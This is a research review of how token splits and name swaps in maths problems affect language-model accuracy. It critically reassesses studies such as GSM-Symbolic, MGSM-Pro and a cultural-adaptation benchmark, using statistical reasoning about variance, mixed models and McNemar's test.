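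These few successes could be luck, because with 164 problems and many attempts at each, one method will occasionally find a solution that the other misses. To test this, the researchers took each successful tokenisation and joined its tokens two at a time, keeping each join only if the new version still worked. For three of the five problems, this found 459 more successful tokenisations, though it never reached the canonical one. For the other two, it found none. In at least some cases, then, many similar tokenisations also worked, which makes pure luck less likely.

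On HumanEval, prompts with typos did better than recut prompts at every value of k. Jain and colleagues suggest that a visible change to the text makes the model's attempts more varied. Variety can't fully explain the advantage, because typos did better even at k = 1, when the model has only one attempt. On average, recutting did more harm. The typos changed one letter in each affected token, and the result was then tokenised normally, while recutting could break up every token in the question.

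Answers to difficult questions can flip either way between right and wrong even when the question is unchanged, which matters when interpreting name swaps. A model that solves a problem about Nancy but fails the same one about Nancie may have been close to failing both.

### Other languages lose more

The work so far is almost entirely in English, which may be the easiest case. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models in 27 languages on six tasks. Their random cuts could split tokens and also move the boundaries between them, and they recut the whole prompt, including the instruction and the answer options. The figures below are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss.

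| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, random cuts (%) | 23.8 | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| Average loss, single characters (%) | 41.0 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Loss on MGSM, random cuts (%) | 27.5 | 19.9 | 7.9 |

Larger models lost a little less accuracy on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages. Qwen3 lost 21.1% at 4 billion parameters and 16.2% at 14 billion.

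Retokenising a text usually adds tokens, so longer input could explain these losses. Ghosh and Jyothi tried to rule this out with school science questions, using only tokenisations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. Accuracy barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%), but it fell more in Arabic (78.3% to 73.0%) and Hungarian (78.9% to 71.1%). The average loss across the 24 languages with results was about 2.8 points. They conclude that changing the token boundaries lowers accuracy independently of length.

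That seems right for Hungarian and Arabic, but the control doesn't isolate the effect of length. A cut that adds at most 5% to the length will usually leave most of the tokens unchanged, so the test compares light and heavy recutting as much as short and long tokenisations. It is still useful here, because a name swap also leaves most of a question's tokens unchanged. The English result suggests that a capable model can handle a few strange tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, at least in multiple-choice science.

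The study also links robustness to *fragmentation*, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical version. Languages with higher fragmentation tended to lose more accuracy, and so did individual English questions. Among questions with the same result under canonical tokens, the odds of a correct answer after recutting were about two thirds lower with each additional token per word. Of these results, this is the most relevant to rare names, since a question full of them would have more tokens per word. But such a question would also have more unusual vocabulary in general, and Ghosh and Jyothi say that they cannot separate fragmentation from other influences, such as how much of a language was in the training data.

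### Phantom edits

Models can also split words into unusual tokens in their own output. *Say Anything but This* tested open models from four families on news articles with about 5% of the content words in square brackets, and instructed them to replace those words and leave everything else alone. In over 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes wrote the same word again in different tokens, which the study calls a *phantom edit*.

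In some of the examples, the model split the capital letter off a name. "Jubilee" went in as [Jub][ilee] and came out as [J][ub][ilee], and "Dormer" went from [Dorm][er] to [D][orm][er]. Ordinary words and acronyms changed in similar ways, such as "HIV" becoming [H][IV].

However, these splits were a minority. In a closer analysis of one model, Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token. Most of these pairs differed only in a leading space, like "February" and " February". About 20% of the edits increased the number of tokens and 2% reduced it. Some of the pairs may come from the set-up, because a word comes right after a bracket when it is in brackets, but after a space in running text. A model that only copied the word and changed the punctuation would then appear to have made an edit.

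The study argues that phantom edits occur because the model mistakes a change of tokens for a real replacement, and so believes it has done the task. As evidence, it reports that blocking the tokens involved cut phantom edits to about 0–5% of attempts and led to more genuine replacements. But blocking a token that spells the old word makes that word harder to repeat, whatever the reason for the repetition, so the result is equally compatible with a model that tends to copy.

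Phantom edits are also unusual outside this task. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) notes that models mostly generate canonical sequences, as Zheng and colleagues also saw. A phantom edit to a name in a maths problem would leave the written name correct, so it could matter only if the new tokens made it harder for the model to connect that mention with the earlier ones. The study did not test this.

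### Unfamiliar cuts and rare names

The GSM8K losses of 6 to 23 points come from experiments that changed the tokenisation of whole prompts. Nearly every word was tokenised in an unusual way, and sometimes the numbers were too. The losses therefore don't show the effect of splitting only a name, which accounts for just four of the words in the pencil problem.

The models had also not seen these splits in training, as in the single-character tests described earlier, whereas the normal split of a rare name is canonical and did appear in training, if only a few times.

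Steger and colleagues show how much such familiarity can matter. They trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. With ordinary training, it scored 94.0% on canonical tokens and lost 29.8 points when the test questions were split into tokens at random. When the training questions were also split in many different ways, the loss almost disappeared. The test words were still in just as many pieces, so the number of pieces can't have caused the original loss. Adding ten worked examples, split in varied ways, to the prompt of a larger Llama model reduced its loss on the same task from 11.5 points to 5.7 without further training.

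A little training on alternative tokenisations doesn't always make a model less sensitive to them. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each tokenised in up to 30 different ways. Accuracy rose by around three points on both canonical and random tokenisations, but the relative loss from switching to random ones stayed at almost 9%.

Qwen3's tokeniser already splits Telugu almost into single characters, so the model was trained on text in that form. Switching to actual single characters lowered its score on Telugu science questions only from 42.7% to 42.0%. Gemma 3 uses longer Telugu tokens, and the same switch lowered its score from 44.8% to 36.0%. The drop in accuracy seems to depend on how far the new tokenisation is from the one used in training.

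Retokenisation probably lowers accuracy more than splitting one name does, but a rare name could still have a larger effect. When "pencils" is split into pieces, the model can often rebuild a word it has learned well, as Yang and colleagues found with single characters. The model may not have learned a rare name well enough to rebuild it, and retokenising common words doesn't test that case.

The earlier capital-city experiment, in which accuracy fell by 7 points, comes closer because it split only the country's name. But those names were normally single tokens, so the split was again one the model had not learned. Changing only how the name in a maths problem is split would at least leave the other tokens unchanged, and a later section uses this as a control.

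## How much does accuracy change when only the names in a maths problem change?

Name swaps are closer to ordinary use than retokenisation. The best-known test of them is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. They turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates, with slots for the names and numbers and a formula for the answer. The pencil problem would have slots for Nancy, the pencils and the numbers 3, 12, 8 and 2, and its formula would multiply the first two numbers and subtract the other two. The researchers filled each template in 50 ways, which gave them 50 sets of 100 questions, each with one version of every template.

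GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before each question and instructions to write out their working. When the names and numbers both changed, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on average than on the original 100 questions. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Scores also varied between sets of changed questions. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini.

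### Names alone

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made sets that changed only the names and sets that changed only the numbers. They published these results as charts of the 50 scores, without averages. The scores varied less with new names than with new numbers, and with new names the score on the original questions was near the centre of the spread. With new numbers, the average fell and the spread widened in almost every model. Changing both lowered the average further. Most of the fall in accuracy therefore came from the numbers.

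In this test, "names" covers foods, places and currencies as well as people, so a names-only version of the pencil problem might turn the pencils into kiwis. A new currency can change a token next to every price. Because the names-only result covers more than changes to people's names, the small effect on the average is more reassuring, but the variation is harder to interpret.

It is also weak evidence about names that tokenisers split into several tokens. Mirzadeh and colleagues filled the slots with common names and did not report how each model's tokeniser split them. Many common names are probably single tokens, in which case most swaps replaced one single-token name with another.

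### A lower average or answers that flip

A name swap can affect a model in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can make problems harder, so that the average falls. It can also change which problems the model gets right without making them harder overall. Suppose that a model answers 87 of 100 questions correctly with the original names and then takes the same questions with new ones:

| | Nothing changes | Answers flip both ways | The average falls |
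|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 87 | 82 | 82 |
| Right only with the original names | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Right only with the new names | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| Accuracy with the new names (%) | 87 | 87 | 82 |

The first two columns have the same accuracy, but in the second the model gets five questions wrong that it first got right, and five right that it first got wrong. A tester who looks only at the average would miss these changes, and one who looks only at the questions the model first got right would see just the five new failures and might conclude that the new names were harmful.

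In most of the names-only charts, the original score is near the centre, as in the middle column. In a later appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues also looked at individual questions. They argued that a model that truly understood a problem would solve every renamed version of it, and that a model that failed the original would fail every renamed version. Gemma2-9B's results fit neither prediction, and they report a similar pattern in the other models.

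That is good evidence that answers flip, but not that new names are harder than old ones. Any model whose answers flip at all will score below 100% on new versions of the problems it first got right, because those include some it solved only narrowly.

### How much the scores should vary

Is a gap of 12 or 15 points between sets surprising? Suppose that a model has an 87% chance of answering each question correctly and that its errors are independent of each other. The number of correct answers out of N questions then has a standard deviation (a measure of the typical distance from the average) of

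$$\sqrt{N p (1-p)} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.87 \times 0.13} \approx 3.4$$

With 50 sets, the best and worst scores would be about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, or about 15 points, even for a model with no weakness for particular names.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) raised this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, using the same formula to calculate the expected variation. They noticed that the published ranges were narrower than the formula implies, and suggested that the recurring templates were the reason.

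Every set contains the same 100 templates, and some templates are easier than others. If template t has its own chance of success, p<sub>t</sub>, and the average of these chances is p, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) becomes

$$\sum_t p_t(1-p_t) = N p(1-p) - \sum_t (p_t - p)^2$$

The last term is zero only if all the templates are equally hard. Otherwise it reduces the variance, so the standard deviation is at most 3.4 points. For example, a model could always solve 74 of the templates, never solve 6, and solve 65% of the versions of each of the other 20. Its average would still be 87%, but only its results on those 20 templates could vary, so the standard deviation would fall to 2.1 points and the expected range to just under 10.

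The published figures for sets with new names and new numbers fit this account:

| Model | Original 100 questions (%) | Average over the 50 sets (%) | Observed standard deviation | Standard deviation if all templates were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 2.99 | 4.07 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.38 | 3.83 |
| Llama3-8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.94 | 4.35 |
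| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 1.87 | 2.20 |

The upper figure applies if the researchers draw the names separately for each question. If they put the same name into all 100 questions of a set, a name that made the model less accurate would lower the whole set's score, and scores could spread more widely than the formula allows. A spread that wide would suggest that the names themselves affected accuracy, but GSM-Symbolic was not designed to test for this.

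The flips are still real. As in the pass@retok experiment, nearly all the models in this test used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token. The exceptions were o1-mini and o1-preview, which did not allow it. With greedy decoding, the chance in the calculation comes from which names and numbers the researchers drew, so if the answer changes, something in the new text changed it.

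The standard deviations in the table give a rough count of how many answers flip between two sets. The probability that a model solves one version of a template and fails another is p<sub>t</sub>(1 − p<sub>t</sub>), and the sum of these probabilities over all templates is the variance. Squaring the observed standard deviation therefore gives the expected number of answers that flip in each direction. For Gemma2-9B, about 9 answers per 100 questions change from right to wrong and about 9 from wrong to right. For GPT-4o, between 3 and 4 change each way. These counts include the effect of new numbers, so changing only the names should flip fewer answers.

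So a range of 15 points needs no special explanation. The models are still sensitive to the edits, but the formula can't show why.

### Two ways to test the average

The fall in the average is a separate matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 new scores with the original score and found a statistically significant difference for nearly every model, with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as the exceptions. Their test treated the original score as an exact value. The average of 50 sets is very precise, so Gemma2-9B's fall of 7.9 points looks enormous, at about 19 standard errors. (A standard error is the typical distance of an estimate from the true value.)

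But the original score also comes from a single set of 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues argued for a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Under that test, the same 7.9-point difference is about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since acknowledged that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions.

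Ivanova and colleagues also suspected that the new questions were harder. In the one template they examined closely, about a collection of toys, the original question has 14 bouncy balls and 62 toys in total. The template draws the number of balls from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, so it cannot produce the original question.

To estimate the effect, they measured how accurately two models add numbers of different lengths, then predicted how often each model would get all three sums in the toy problem right. The predicted rate for Phi-3.5-mini was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's total drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8B, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers one template out of 100, so it shows only that larger numbers are a possible explanation for the drop.

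Tokenisation may also contribute to this. Phi-3.5-mini's tokeniser gives every digit its own token, so changing 62 toys to 162 adds a token. Llama3's tokeniser puts up to three digits in one token, so the same change adds none. The two models differ in many other ways, but changing numbers is clearly not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of changing names.

### What a mixed model adds

Neither of those tests makes use of the fact that the original question and its 50 versions share a template. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, did so with a *mixed model*, a type of regression that allows for groups of related observations. They reran the test on 20 of the original models, all with publicly available weights, and fitted this equation to each one separately:

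$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Variant} + u_{\text{Id}}$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- The left side is the *log-odds* of a correct answer. A probability of 87% corresponds to odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7, and the equation uses the logarithm of the odds because it can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
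- β<sub>0</sub> is the starting level, the log-odds for an original question from a template of average difficulty.
- Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so β<sub>1</sub> is the effect of interest. If it corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.6, for instance, a question with an 87% chance of a correct answer falls to 80%.
- u<sub>Id</sub> is an adjustment for each template. It is positive for easy templates and negative for hard ones, and the model assumes that these adjustments follow a bell curve around zero. This is the "random effect" that makes the model mixed.

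Without the last term, the regression would treat the 5,000 new questions as independent, when they are 50 versions of each of 100 problems. To judge significance, Długosz and colleagues drew 100 templates at random with replacement and refitted the equation, repeating this 2,000 times to see how often the effect changed sign. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a rerun with Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models, resampled whole templates for the same reason, but it mainly studied irrelevant added clauses, which a later section covers.

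Długosz and colleagues found a significant effect in 8 of the 20 models, before any correction for running 20 tests. Even if no model were affected, that many tests would produce about one false positive on average. Eight is well above that, so some of the models probably did do worse on the new versions. The other twelve may also have been affected, since the test can easily miss a drop of a few points when there is only one original version of each template to compare against.

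They then found that the integers in the new versions are larger overall than those in the originals, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so the share of numbers below some cut-off is 12 percentage points higher in the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the lengths of the answers and judged that the range of numbers had not grown much.

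To separate this from the other changes, Długosz and colleagues added a second term to the equation:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Variant} + \beta_2 \cdot \gamma_c + u_{\text{Id}}$$

γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the integers written as digits in the question, and the c means that its average has been subtracted. The pencil problem has a γ of about 2.8. Multiplying each of its four numbers by ten would add one per number, raising γ to about 6.8. With this term in the equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

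The eight models also failed in different ways. Długosz and colleagues gave them the questions with four other styles of worked example. One reworded the solutions, one laid them out under headings such as "Given" and "To find", and two used short Python programs, which leave the arithmetic to the computer. In five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant with any of them.

- Phi-2 kept the effect in both of the prose styles and lost it when it wrote programs, which suggests trouble with arithmetic.
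- Gemma-2B kept it after simple rewording but lost it with the headings. Długosz and colleagues suspect weak binding between quantities and the things they belong to.
- Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B showed it only with the original examples, and large numbers bothered them little, so learned patterns seem the likeliest cause.
- Llama-3-8B often returned nothing at all in the prose styles, as if the new format and the problem were too much together.

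Długosz and colleagues rightly present these explanations as hypotheses, because an effect that is significant with one prompt and not with another may have hardly changed in size. The binding explanation is the most relevant to names, but it is based on a model that solved only 11% of the original questions in Apple's test.

A larger limitation here is that Długosz and colleagues analysed only the sets in which names and numbers change together. Their second equation removes some of the influence of the numbers, but it does not isolate the effect of names because γ does not account for fractions, number words or the difficulty of each calculation. Applying a mixed model to Apple's names-only sets would be a more direct test, but nobody in this exchange did so.

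### Newer models with only the names changed

Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) report more recent names-only scores in *MGSM-Pro*. They made templates from 248 grade-school questions in MGSM, the multilingual set mentioned in the previous section, and produced five versions of each question for every kind of change. For the names-only versions, they changed the names of people, places and pets, which is closer to an ordinary name swap than Apple's broader category. They tested the models without worked examples and with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

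These are the English results for ten of the 18 models:

| Model | Original (%) | New names only (%) | New numbers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.4 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
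| Gemma 3 4B | 85.5 | 85.6 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.1 | 84.7 | 87.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.3 | 80.5 | 56.0 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 points across the 17 models with a names-only score, compared with 10.8 points for changing the numbers. Fourteen of the 17 scored lower with new names and three scored slightly higher. Names therefore still affect accuracy less than numbers do in models from late 2025 and early 2026, as Mirzadeh and colleagues found for earlier models in 2024.

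The results for two models look more like unstable behaviour in those particular models than a general effect of names. Qwen 3 32B lost more accuracy from new names than from new numbers. But it scored higher, at 87.3%, when the questions had an irrelevant sentence as well as new names, which is hard to explain if the names were the problem. Gemma 2 27B lost almost 10 points in English and over 16 in French but gained nearly 6 in Chinese.

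When only the names changed, DeepSeek V3 lost 1.1 points on average over nine languages and GPT-OSS 120B lost 0.2. These names-only scores appear in an appendix. The study's main results include a condition that also adds an irrelevant sentence, in which the two models lost 4.7 and 4.0 points. Xu and colleagues give no names-only score for GPT-5, and its fall from 96.8% to 93.3% in English comes from the condition with both changes.

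Gemini 3.0 Pro's fall of 1.6 points amounts to four questions out of 248. The model got about five of the original questions wrong, and an average of nine with new names. Most of the other models' scores also fell, which makes pure chance less likely. But all the models answered the same 248 questions, so a few awkward templates could have lowered all their scores.

Models may also do better on the original questions because they have been trained on them, as the questions have been public for years. Comparing accuracy on the original and renamed versions can't distinguish this advantage from a penalty caused by the new names. Comparing the five renamed versions with each other would remove the advantage, since none of them is the original, but Xu and colleagues report only their average.

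The average change is similar in the other languages, with Gemini 3.0 Pro falling from 90.2% to 89.1% across all nine and Claude Sonnet 4 from 83.9% to 83.6%. The versions in these languages also replaced English names with local ones, which the next section covers.

### When the wording changes too

On harder problems, the nearest test changes much more than the names. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, took 130 competition-style problems and had two language models rewrite each one four times. The numbers stayed the same, while the names, the setting, the wording and the letters for unknown quantities all changed. Of the 34 models they tested, 28 scored lower on the rewritten problems:

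| Model | Original (%) | Rewritten (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.4 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 79.4 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4 | 48.9 | −9.6 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.5 |

GPT-5's loss amounts to one problem out of 130. Several very small models lost far more, but another, Qwen3-0.6B, gained 3.2 points. With 130 problems, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so many of the mid-sized changes are weak evidence on their own. The open models also chose their tokens partly at random, so unlike in Apple's test, some of their answers could have changed even if the question had not.

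A rewrite can also change the answer by accident, and the example that Kirtane and colleagues use to illustrate their method seems to do so. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali, so

$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x}$$

and x is 5. In the rewritten version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of first editions to signed copies would be the same if Alice acquired 4y more first editions or if Bob gave her y of his signed copies. The answer key still has 5. But a signed copy need not be a first edition, so read literally, Bob's gift leaves Alice with 16 of them:

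$$\frac{16+4y}{12} = \frac{16}{12-y}$$

Now y is 8, which the test would mark as an error even though it follows from the wording of the question. Kirtane and colleagues checked the rewrites by hand, and one faulty example does not discredit the other 519. But it does show an advantage of changing only the names, which is much less likely to alter the problem.

Długosz and colleagues list another test, GSM-Identity (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026), among those derived from GSM8K. It evaluates models through equivalence transformations.

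### Repaired templates in fifteen languages

The most recent study in this line, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, October 2026), rebuilt Apple's 100 templates, corrected ambiguous questions and added an automatic check that each template can reproduce its original question. This deals with the fault Ivanova and colleagues had found. Native speakers then used language models to help produce versions in 14 other languages, and the researchers filled each template 20 times.

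The new versions of the questions changed both names and numbers, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of names either. Across 705 combinations of an open model and a language, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on the new versions than on the originals. In a mixed-effects model with extra terms for the language model and the language, the new versions lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.30, which would reduce an 87% chance of a correct answer to about 83%. The loss was largest in Russian, at 5.5 points, and smallest in English, at 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for English was −0.6 to 4.0, which includes zero, so even changing names and numbers together had no clear effect there.

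Enevoldsen and colleagues also worked out how much data such a test needs. With 100 templates and 20 versions of each, a model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points. More versions of each template would hardly reduce this error, because 93% of the remaining variance comes from differences between templates. Halving the error would take about 400 templates.

That applies to a model's overall score. Comparing two names is easier because both can go into the same templates, which cancels out most of the difference in difficulty between templates. Extra versions are useful here. A test with 100 templates might therefore detect an effect of names that is smaller than the uncertainty in the overall score, provided that the researchers compare answers template by template.

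Enevoldsen and colleagues' study is the only one in this section that includes the tokeniser in its analysis. They measured *fertility* (tokens per word, also called fragmentation) and compared each model with other models in the same language. Models with higher fertility did not do significantly worse (−0.04 in log-odds per standard deviation, p = 0.19). By comparison, the amount of web text in a language had an effect of 0.77.

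This is weak evidence against a large effect of tokenisation. Languages whose grammar is less like English tend to have high fertility in all the models (a correlation of 0.8). Comparing models removes the part of fertility that the models share, which may cause most of the harm. Fertility also averages over every word in a problem, so a few badly split names would hardly change it.

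## Do names from less familiar cultures lower accuracy through their tokens?

Tokenisers tend to keep frequent names whole, and most are trained mainly on English text. They are therefore more likely to split a name common in Somalia or Moldova than "Nancy". If splitting names lowers accuracy, changing "Nancy" to a Somali name should lower accuracy more than changing it to "Mary".

Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, ran a test close to this one, but they changed much more than names. They used GPT-4o to find everything in the GSM8K test questions that might differ between cultures. They dropped 121 questions with nothing to change, which left 1,198. Personal names occurred in 87.1% of these, currency signs in 31.8%, foods in 11.2% and family members in 4.9%. They compiled local replacements by hand and inserted them with a script to make six English versions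 of the test, for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname, all with the original numbers.

Fourteen models, mostly from 2024, attempted each question three times, and a question counted as correct only if all three attempts were right. This can magnify a small loss in accuracy. If attempts were independent, a fall from 98% to 97% accuracy per attempt would lower the score from 94.1% to 91.3%, or almost three points. Attempts at the same question usually succeed or fail together, which weakens the effect, but these drops are still not directly comparable with the single-attempt drops in the previous section.

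All 14 models scored lower on all six versions. The headline drops range from 0.3 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Haiti) to 5.9 points (Llama-3.1-8B on Somalia), but the appendix lists a larger drop of 6.3 points for Phi-3 Medium on Solomon Islands.

### McNemar's test

Each model answered the same questions in both forms, so the researchers could pair the results. McNemar's test uses only the questions where the result flipped:

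- b is the number of questions that the model got right in the original and wrong in the adapted version.
- c is the number that it got wrong in the original and right in the adapted version.

If neither version is harder, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates how often chance would produce a split as uneven as the one observed. A common approximation is

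$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Whether a drop is statistically significant depends on the number of flips as well as the size of the drop. On the Haitian version, Gemini 2.0 Flash had b = 32 and c = 10, a net loss of 22 questions, or 1.8 points. On the Pakistani version, Phi-3 Medium had b = 122 and c = 102, a net loss of 20 questions, or 1.7 points. The drops are almost equal, but χ² is 10.5 for Gemini and 1.6 for Phi-3. Phi-3's answers flip so often that a net loss of 20 could easily be due to chance.

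| Model | Original, strict accuracy (%) | Smallest drop (points) | Largest drop (points) | Countries with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Mistral Saba | 87 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 77 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 82 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 83 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 91 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3 |
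| Phi-4 | 91 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 86 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 92 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 6 |

Of the 84 comparisons, 51 are significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would give about four. For most of these models, the lower accuracy on the adapted questions is not due to chance. McNemar's test can't show which of the changes lowered accuracy.

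Mistral Saba is the most interesting exception, because its developer trained it on data from the Middle East and South Asia. It lost 48 questions and gained 45 on the Pakistani version, and Karim and colleagues suggest that cultural familiarity helped it. The evidence for a special benefit in Pakistan is weak, though, because Saba was stable in all six countries. It did almost as well on the Haitian version, where it had no such advantage, losing 46 questions and gaining 42. Its accuracy fell by 0.3 points in Pakistan and by an average of about 1.0 point in the other five countries. That difference is about nine questions, and with 93 flips the net change varies by about √93, or ten questions, through chance alone.

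### Five extra tokens

Karim and colleagues list tokenisation among several possible causes. Their evidence is a single question about three people who share the housework. Changing the names from Amalia, Megan and Dior to Aleksandr, Nicolae and d'Albert lengthens the question from 104 to 109 tokens in OpenAI's tokeniser. They say this does not establish an effect on reasoning.

The example has a further problem, because more than the names changed. "Amalia's work" has become "Aleksandr work" and "Dior's work" has become "d'Albert work". A possessive ending usually takes a token of its own, so the missing endings probably hid two of the roughly seven tokens that the new names added. The pronouns stayed the same, so the adapted question says that mowing the lawn "took her 4 hours", although Aleksandr is normally a man's name. The answer is still 18 hours, but it is now unclear whether "her"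 means Aleksandr or somebody else. If a model failed this question, the cause could be the grammar, the pronoun or the tokens.

Other printed examples contain stray spaces. ".75 gift bags" becomes ". 75 gift bags", "1/4" becomes "1 / 4", and "multiple-choice" becomes "multiple - choice". The script apparently split each question into words and punctuation marks, then rejoined them with spaces. The added spaces change tokens throughout a question, including in its numbers, for reasons unrelated to culture.

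Some names also became longer for reasons unrelated to culture. In a question about selling chocolate bars, the Pakistani version changes Lisa and Peter to Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah. Replacing first names with full names would add tokens at every mention in any country's version.

### Foods, money and relatives

Several of the errors that Karim and colleagues describe have little to do with names. In one original question, Tom gives his wife an anniversary trip with plane tickets at $5,000 each, and the expected answer includes two tickets. In the Solomon Islands version, the trip is a Christmas present for a "tambu man", or father-in-law, and GPT-4o's answer included only one ticket. That is a reasonable reading, since people often give relatives a trip without going along, but it is an error under the answer key.

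Another question asks how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have. The Somali version uses maroodi, shabeel and gorgor instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misidentified the gorgor as a giraffe, counted four legs for each of the ten birds, and answered 68 instead of 48. Its arithmetic was correct given that mistake.

In a third example, the price of filling a pool changes from "$.1" per cubic foot to "HTG .1" in Haitian gourdes. GPT-4o used a price of one gourde per cubic foot, which is ten times too high. Karim and colleagues suggest that gourde amounts with decimals were rare in its training data. The added space before the decimal point may also have contributed, because it makes the point look like a full stop after an abbreviation.

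To see how common such errors were, the researchers had a language model sort 18,887 errors into six types. The last two columns here compare the original questions with the average of the six adapted versions:

| Type of error | Share of all errors (%) | Original questions | Average adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 54.7 | 1,362 | 1,495 |
| Calculation | 34.5 | 890 | 938 |
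| Misunderstood relationship | 4.5 | 65 | 131 |
| Unit or currency | 4.0 | 0 | 124 |
| Misread problem | 1.5 | 0 | 49 |
| Other or unclear | 0.8 | 0 | 24 |

An adapted version produced about 444 more errors than the original. Of these, 190 (43%) involved relationships or currencies, so replacing people's names would not have caused them. Relationships and currencies account for only 8.5% of all errors because most of the total would have occurred without the adaptation.

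These counts are rough. The appendix lists 3,276 errors for Llama-3.1-70B, almost the same number as for the much weaker 8B model, but the 70B model's accuracy implies only about 1,000. The labelling model may also have been more likely to attribute errors to a currency when it was unfamiliar.

Names also don't stand out among the errors. Questions that mention people or their roles make up 90.7% of the test and 89.2% of the errors. Those that mention money and commerce make up 35.2% of the test but 44.8% of the errors, and those that mention food and drink make up 14.4% of the test but 22.2% of the errors. However, a feature of nine questions in ten could hardly stand out, and questions about prices may be harder even in their original form.

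### A similar drop in every country

The average drop over the 14 models was 1.8 points for Haiti, 1.9 for Moldova, 2.3 for Suriname and Solomon Islands, and 2.5 for Pakistan and Somalia. If splitting names were the main cause, the drop should depend on how each country's names are tokenised and would probably differ more between countries. A cause common to all six versions fits these results better. It could be the stray spaces, or the models may have seen the original questions in training and had an advantage on those alone.

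A seventh version, with new American names and foods inserted by the same script, would have helped to separate these causes from culture. The nearest comparison is the English names-only test in the previous section, where accuracy fell by a median of 1.6 points even though the new names were also English.

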